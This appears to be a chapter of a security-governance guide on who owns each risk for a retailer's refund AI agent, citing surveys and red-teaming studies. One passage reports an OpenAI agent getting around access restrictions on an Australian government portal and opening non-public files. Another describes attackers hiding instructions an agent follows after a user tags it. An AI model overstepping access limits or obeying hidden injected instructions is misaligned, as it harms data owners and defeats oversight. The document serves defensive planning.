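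The retailer built its agent and runs it, so all of this advice applies. If the retailer sells the agent to a chain of garden centres, it also becomes a vendor, and the chain becomes an operator. The chain needs its own threat model and tests, however good the vendor's were, because its policies are different. The retailer's red team tested the agent with a returns policy for mugs, but the chain guarantees its plants for a year and refunds customers who send a photograph of a dead one. The retailer's report doesn't cover faked photographs of dead plants.

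In its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes security as a responsibility that developers and deployers share with tool providers, users and the hosts of outside services. That is a fair description, but when five parties share a responsibility, each can easily neglect it.

The six agencies therefore recommend that an organisation's policies define legal accountability and name an owner for each risk. In one of their scenarios, several agents together wrongly approve a payment, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused the error. The retailer should name the accountable person in advance, because it may not be possible to establish responsibility from the logs.

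### Doing, answering, advising and accepting

"Responsible for security" can mean four things:

- **Doing** the task, such as writing the payment check.
- **Answering** for it, which means having to explain the result even if somebody else did the work.
- **Advising** on it, which means giving an expert opinion that others may reject.
- **Accepting** the residual risk, which means deciding that the organisation will live with a possible loss.

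In IMDA's case study, PwC Singapore separates most of these for its report-drafting application, which uses three agents. Four parties share the work:

| Party | Duty | Kind of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Use case owner | Confirms that the use is appropriate and that people oversee it properly | Answering |
| Technology Risk Management Team | Helps to assess the risks and advises on access rights, tools and data sources | Advising |
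| AI Factory, the development unit | Builds and maintains the application and its guardrails, and monitors for model changes | Doing |
| End users and subject specialists | Check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it | Doing |

The arrangement makes one owner responsible for the use case, so the developers and the risk team can't each treat the other as responsible. But the AI Factory both builds the guardrails and monitors the application, and the published duties don't specify who accepts the residual risk. These two gaps matter more for the retailer than for PwC. At PwC, a specialist reads every draft before use, which limits the harm, but nobody reads most of the refund agent's decisions before the money goes out.

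The person who accepts a risk should have the authority to pay for the losses it could cause. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date will accept too much risk, while a head of security who is blamed for every incident but gets no credit for faster refunds will accept too little. At the retailer, the head of customer support controls the budget that covers bad refunds, and could accept losses of up to £10,000 a day. A data leak that might cost £1 million is beyond that authority, however unlikely it is, so the finance director decides whether to accept that risk.

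Many companies have no obvious person to make the larger decisions. The UK government's *Cyber Security Labour Market Survey and Sectoral Analysis 2025* reports that 27% of businesses have a board member responsible for cyber security, down from 38% in 2021. Among large businesses the figure is 66%. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 49% of organisations had a chief information security officer, up from 31% in 2023.

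An exception lets an agent run for a limited time without a control that the baseline requires, and somebody must accept the risk. The record should include the missing control, what replaces it, who accepted the risk and when the exception ends. The end date matters most because exceptions otherwise accumulate. If the security team grants two a month and none expires, 24 will be open after a year. If each lasts three months, about six will be open at any time, which is few enough for one person to check.

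### Eight tasks at the retailer

The retailer could allocate the work on its refund agent like this:

| Task | Does it | Answers for it | Advises | Accepts what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Product engineers | Product manager | Security team, a support supervisor | Head of customer support |
| Baseline | Security team | Head of security | Product engineers | Finance director |
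| Template | Security team | Head of security | Engineers who use it | Finance director |
| Exceptions | Product manager requests them | Head of security, who keeps the record | Security team | Head of customer support, or the finance director for larger risks |
| Red team | Testers from outside the product team | Head of security | Product engineers | Head of customer support |
| Repair | Product engineers | Product manager | The testers, who also retest | Head of customer support |
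| Monitoring | The person on duty, then the relevant team | Product manager | Security team | Head of customer support |
| Shutdown | Anyone on duty | Head of security | Payments engineers | Head of customer support |

The first row gives threat modelling to the product engineers, not to the security team as in IMDA's illustration, because the engineers know where the data go and will have to update the threat model whenever they add a tool. The security team can lead the first session and review later versions. The finance director accepts the risks of the baseline and the template because a flaw in either could affect every agent the retailer owns.

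Anyone on duty can stop the agent without asking permission, because a mistaken stop only delays some refunds, while a late one lets an attack continue. Restarting the agent is less urgent, so it can require approval from both the product manager and the head of security.

Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, recommends a tested shutdown procedure that cancels the agent's queued actions as well as its credentials. If 30 approved refunds of £80 are waiting in the payments queue, cancelling only the agent's key may not stop the £2,400 from being paid. Goli, an engineer at the bank Capital One, also wants a named owner for every security question. She suggests the identity team for identities, a risk owner for authorisation, the platform team for enforcement while the agent runs, and security operations for logs. The retailer has three security staff, so one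 person would hold several of these jobs.

Someone must also notify any outsiders the agent has harmed. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that was researching government spending on medicines when it got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. This happened on 18 June 2026, but Services Australia, the agency concerned, did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. The retailer should make the head of security responsible for notifying those affected, and name a deputy to cover holidays.

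### Who does the work now

Companies disagree about who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports an industry survey in which 28% of organisations hold security or IT responsible, 25% development or engineering, and 18% the business or product owner. Another 15% are unsure. The split might reflect sensible differences between companies, but the 15% that are unsure seem to have no plan for assigning responsibility.

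There is little evidence on who does the red teaming, partly because companies keep that work confidential. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 AI practitioners. The interviews were based on work the practitioners had published, so the study leaves out anyone whose employer publishes nothing.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) looks at more ordinary workplaces, through interviews with 17 people in or near generative-AI red teaming in China. More than half had under a year's experience. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers who were defending the system, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most interviewees tested for harmful content rather than theft of money, and 17 interviews can't show how common such teams are. But in any organisation, a junior tester who finds a serious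 flaw in a senior engineer's design will have trouble getting it fixed.

The larger surveys cover skills, and most come from organisations with a commercial interest in the subject. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, surveyed 16,029 people for *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). AI was the skill that respondents' teams most often lacked (41%), and 28% lacked application security, which means securing the software a company builds. The share reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% in 2024 to 59%. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, surveyed almost 1,000 people in 2026 and likewise found that skills gaps had overtaken staff shortages as a concern.

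Employers are trying to hire people with these skills. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that employers asked for AI skills in 28.5% of security job adverts in the G7 countries, up from 14.2% a year earlier. In a survey by Cisco, a vendor of security products, 49% of employers struggled to find junior candidates with hands-on experience of AI agents, and 48% struggled to find enough technical depth in security. Few junior candidates are likely to have had much practice with agents, so the retailer will probably have to train someone it already employs.

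Interview studies give a better idea of what people don't know. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff in security operations centres, who watch for and respond to attacks. Many admitted they didn't understand what language models can do. One asked who would be responsible if a model made a mistake, and whether it would be the vendor. Another expected colleagues to eventually trust the model and skip the review. They were discussing AI tools for their own work, but a company would turn to the same people for advice on its customer-service agent.

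Developers have gaps too. For *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 experts from 12 companies in Germany. They attributed the difficulties of developing secure software mainly to high complexity, low security awareness and unsuitable processes, all made worse by a shortage of skilled staff. The study covers software in general, and agents add a new kind of attack.

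### A gate, a champion or a platform

A company with few people who understand both security and agents has to choose where to put them. It can keep them in one central team that reviews every agent before release. It can spread them among the product teams, or train an engineer in each team as a "security champion" who spends part of the week on security. Or it can put them in a platform team, which runs shared services that enforce the controls for everyone.

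Central security review suits a company with a few dangerous agents, because the reviewers see all of them, apply the same standard and have the authority to reject an agent. But reviewers tend to get involved late. In Ren and colleagues' study, eleven participants described red teaming that started after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design requires expensive rework, which managers resist.

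A review gate also creates a queue. If the retailer's specialists can review two agents a month and product teams submit three, 12 agents will be waiting after a year, and the newest will wait six months for its review. Some teams will then call their agents "experiments" to avoid the review.

Security champions take part from the first design meeting. An engineer who works with order records every day can point out that one field contains text typed by customers, before anyone writes code that depends on it. In ISC2's survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations were cross-training employees from outside the security team, so the approach is at least feasible.

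The weakness is that a champion reports to the product manager, who also sets the deadlines. One engineer in Ren and colleagues' study, who also worked as a red teamer on a virtual try-on app, described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. A champion in that position needs a second manager in the security team to go to, and protected time for security work, such as half a day a week, that isn't cut before a launch.

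A platform team works best for a company with many similar agents. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach, based on IBM researchers' tests of two proprietary agent products in 2025. The tests found serious flaws in both, despite the stricter coding standards and reviews that are usual for such products. They conclude that agents have become too complicated for typical developers to secure, and want researchers to supply ready-made protections, such as hardened sandboxes, that developers can add without becoming experts. This is a reasonable inference from two products, but the tests didn't compare teams with and without such tools.

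The same tests show how a platform can fail. One of the products was a platform for building agents. Its makers imposed few restrictions because they assumed that users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production, but users could also assume that the platform already had them. The developers of the other product relied on a company cloud that had safely hosted ordinary applications. Its monitoring did not flag the testers' activity because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. A platform team therefore needs to publish what it does and does not protect against.

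The product team will always have to do some of the work, because a platform can't be used to decide whether a dead plant deserves a refund. The retailer has only one agent that handles money, so its cheapest sensible arrangement is a shared gateway, one trained champion and outside testers for the yearly exercise. It should reserve the gate for agents that can spend money or read customers' records. If it reaches 20 agents, a full platform team will start to pay for itself.

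### Should builders test their own work?

The argument for independent testers is that builders want to launch, which gives them a reason to call a flaw minor, and that they tend to repeat in their tests the assumptions they made in their design. The developers of one product that Eykholt and colleagues tested believed that a user who tagged an issue for the agent had consented to everything the agent then did. But attackers could hide instructions where the user wouldn't see them, so the user didn't know what they were approving. A team that regards the tag as consent has no reason to test what the agent does afterwards.

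Product engineers reply that outsiders don't understand the product. A tester who has never processed a return may spend days on unusual injection attacks and miss that customers can claim three times on one order. If an outsider needs three days to learn the system, a two-week exercise leaves only seven working days for testing.

The engineers are right that testers need information, but testers can have it without being part of the team. Eykholt and colleagues had the code and an infrastructure diagram for the first product. This access made their analysis faster, though they didn't strictly need it and thought a determined attacker could have worked out much the same. A half-day briefing could save the retailer most of those three days.

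Knowing the system can also limit what testers look for. A researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model become less creative and look for flaws along the same lines. The retailer could therefore have the testers work without inside information for the first two days, then give them the design documents and access to an engineer who answers questions.

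Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee independence, because the client pays the bill. Ren and colleagues interviewed two people who worked for such firms. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win. The other said that leaders angrily ordered the attacks to stop after the team got into the systems behind a weather-prediction service. In-house security chiefs face pressure too. Deloitte reports that companies now judge many of them partly on the business value they enable, which could make them slower to block a profitable launch.

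The most important questions are who can stop the test, who can edit the report and who reads it first. The retailer's rules of engagement let the head of customer support, who also answers for the agent's losses, end the test for safety reasons. It would be better to require a written reason for every early stop and have the testers send their findings to the finance director and the product team at the same time. The product team can add comments but shouldn't be able to delete anything.

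None of these studies compared the flaws that insiders and outsiders found in the same agent. The interviews are good evidence that testers face pressure, but weaker evidence of how many flaws stay hidden as a result.

### Refused repairs, unapproved tools and changed models

Suppose the red team reports that the agent still promises refunds that the payment check blocks, and the product team declines to fix it. The repair would cost £9,000 of engineers' time, and the team has a Christmas deadline. The team may be right about its priorities, but only the head of customer support has the authority to accept the risk, and needs figures to decide. If the agent makes five false promises a day and the retailer honours each at £40, the flaw costs £200 a day, and the repair pays for itself in 45 days. If the head of customer support still prefers to wait, the decision goes into the record of exceptions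 with an end date. The security team can appeal to the finance director, but it should be able to block the launch itself only if the flaw breaks the baseline.

Rewards might prevent some of these disputes. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) reports a course experiment with 84 students in 14 teams. Some teams could earn bonus points for improving their results on automatic security scanners, and their code had significantly fewer security issues for its size than the other teams' code. However, the experiment used the same kind of scanner result to award points and to measure success, so the students may just have learned to pass the scans. A scanner would also not detect a false promise to a customer. The retailer would do better to reward a team for how quickly it repairs flaws that the testers have confirmed, because the testers also check the repair.

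An unapproved tool creates a different problem, because nobody decided whether to allow it. If an engineer with a backlog of French emails connects the refund agent to a free translation service through an MCP server, every French customer's complaint goes to an unknown company. The security team should disconnect the server and revoke any keys it could have accessed, while the product team works out which emails it received. The engineer is accountable for breaking the rule, and the head of security for the gateway's failure to refuse the connection.

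How the retailer treats the engineer affects whether it hears about the next case. Harsh punishment teaches people to hide their shortcuts, and engineers will still need a way to translate the French emails. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend verifying the source of outside components and keeping a register of trusted ones. This works only if components can be added to the register quickly. Few engineers would bypass a two-day review for tools that can only read text, but many would bypass a six-week one.

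A model change starts outside the company, so the retailer first needs someone responsible for noticing it. PwC assigns this job to its AI Factory, which handles updates through its normal change process instead of leaving them to users. The retailer's product manager could take this on by receiving the supplier's notices and starting the tests a new version requires.

The decision is harder if the new version fails a test and the supplier is about to withdraw the old one. The supplier may have broken its contract, but customers with wrong refunds will complain to the retailer. The head of customer support can pause the agent, accept the risk, or reduce it, for example by lowering the limit for automatic refunds from £100 to £30 until the engineers fix the fault. Other companies may be in the same position that week. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that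 almost all of 30 prominent agents depended on three families of models. If one of those families gets worse, outside testers will be busy, so the retailer should reserve some of their time in advance.

### A bought agent that nobody can inspect

A company that buys an agent often can't see the model, the instructions or the test results. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information about the safety of those 30 agents, as they stood at the end of 2025:

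| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by third parties | 23 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

These figures cover only what developers publish, which may be less than what they do. A large customer might get a test report under a confidentiality agreement. But only four of the 30 developers sent the researchers substantive comments, which suggests that a small retailer is unlikely to get detailed answers.

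Responsibility is especially unclear for agents that customers assemble on a vendor's platform. Staufer and colleagues found that such platforms generally offer optional guardrails and leave customers to set them up. Their example is HubSpot's Breeze, whose customers have no way to inspect the model and may use it in ways HubSpot can't anticipate. HubSpot had commissioned a penetration test of Breeze but didn't publish the method or the results.

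The six agencies advise organisations to include only components that the owner fully understands and whose risks it accepts. Taken literally, this advice rules out almost every commercial agent, because nobody outside the vendor fully understands one. IMDA's advice is easier to follow. It suggests that buyers ask vendors for disclosures about the agent's capabilities and data handling, and for technical features such as narrowly scoped access keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the vendor can't provide them, the buyer should look for an alternative, build its own, or give the agent a more limited task.

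Suppose the retailer wants to replace its refund agent with one from a vendor that will not share any test results. The security team can still attack the agent from outside with test accounts, if the contract allows it, but would learn little about why an attack worked, so the retailer's own controls matter more. The retailer can give the agent a key that only lets it read order statuses, and keep the payments tool behind the retailer's own gateway. It should also keep its own way of cancelling that key, because on some business platforms the only documented stop control shuts down every agent at once.

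The head of customer support would then have to decide with much less information than before, and so should accept a smaller risk. It could be reasonable to let an uninspected agent tell customers where their parcels are, if it can see only the parcels of the customer who asks. But the agent should not be allowed to pay £10,000 a day in refunds until the vendor shows its test results or the retailer has run its own tests.
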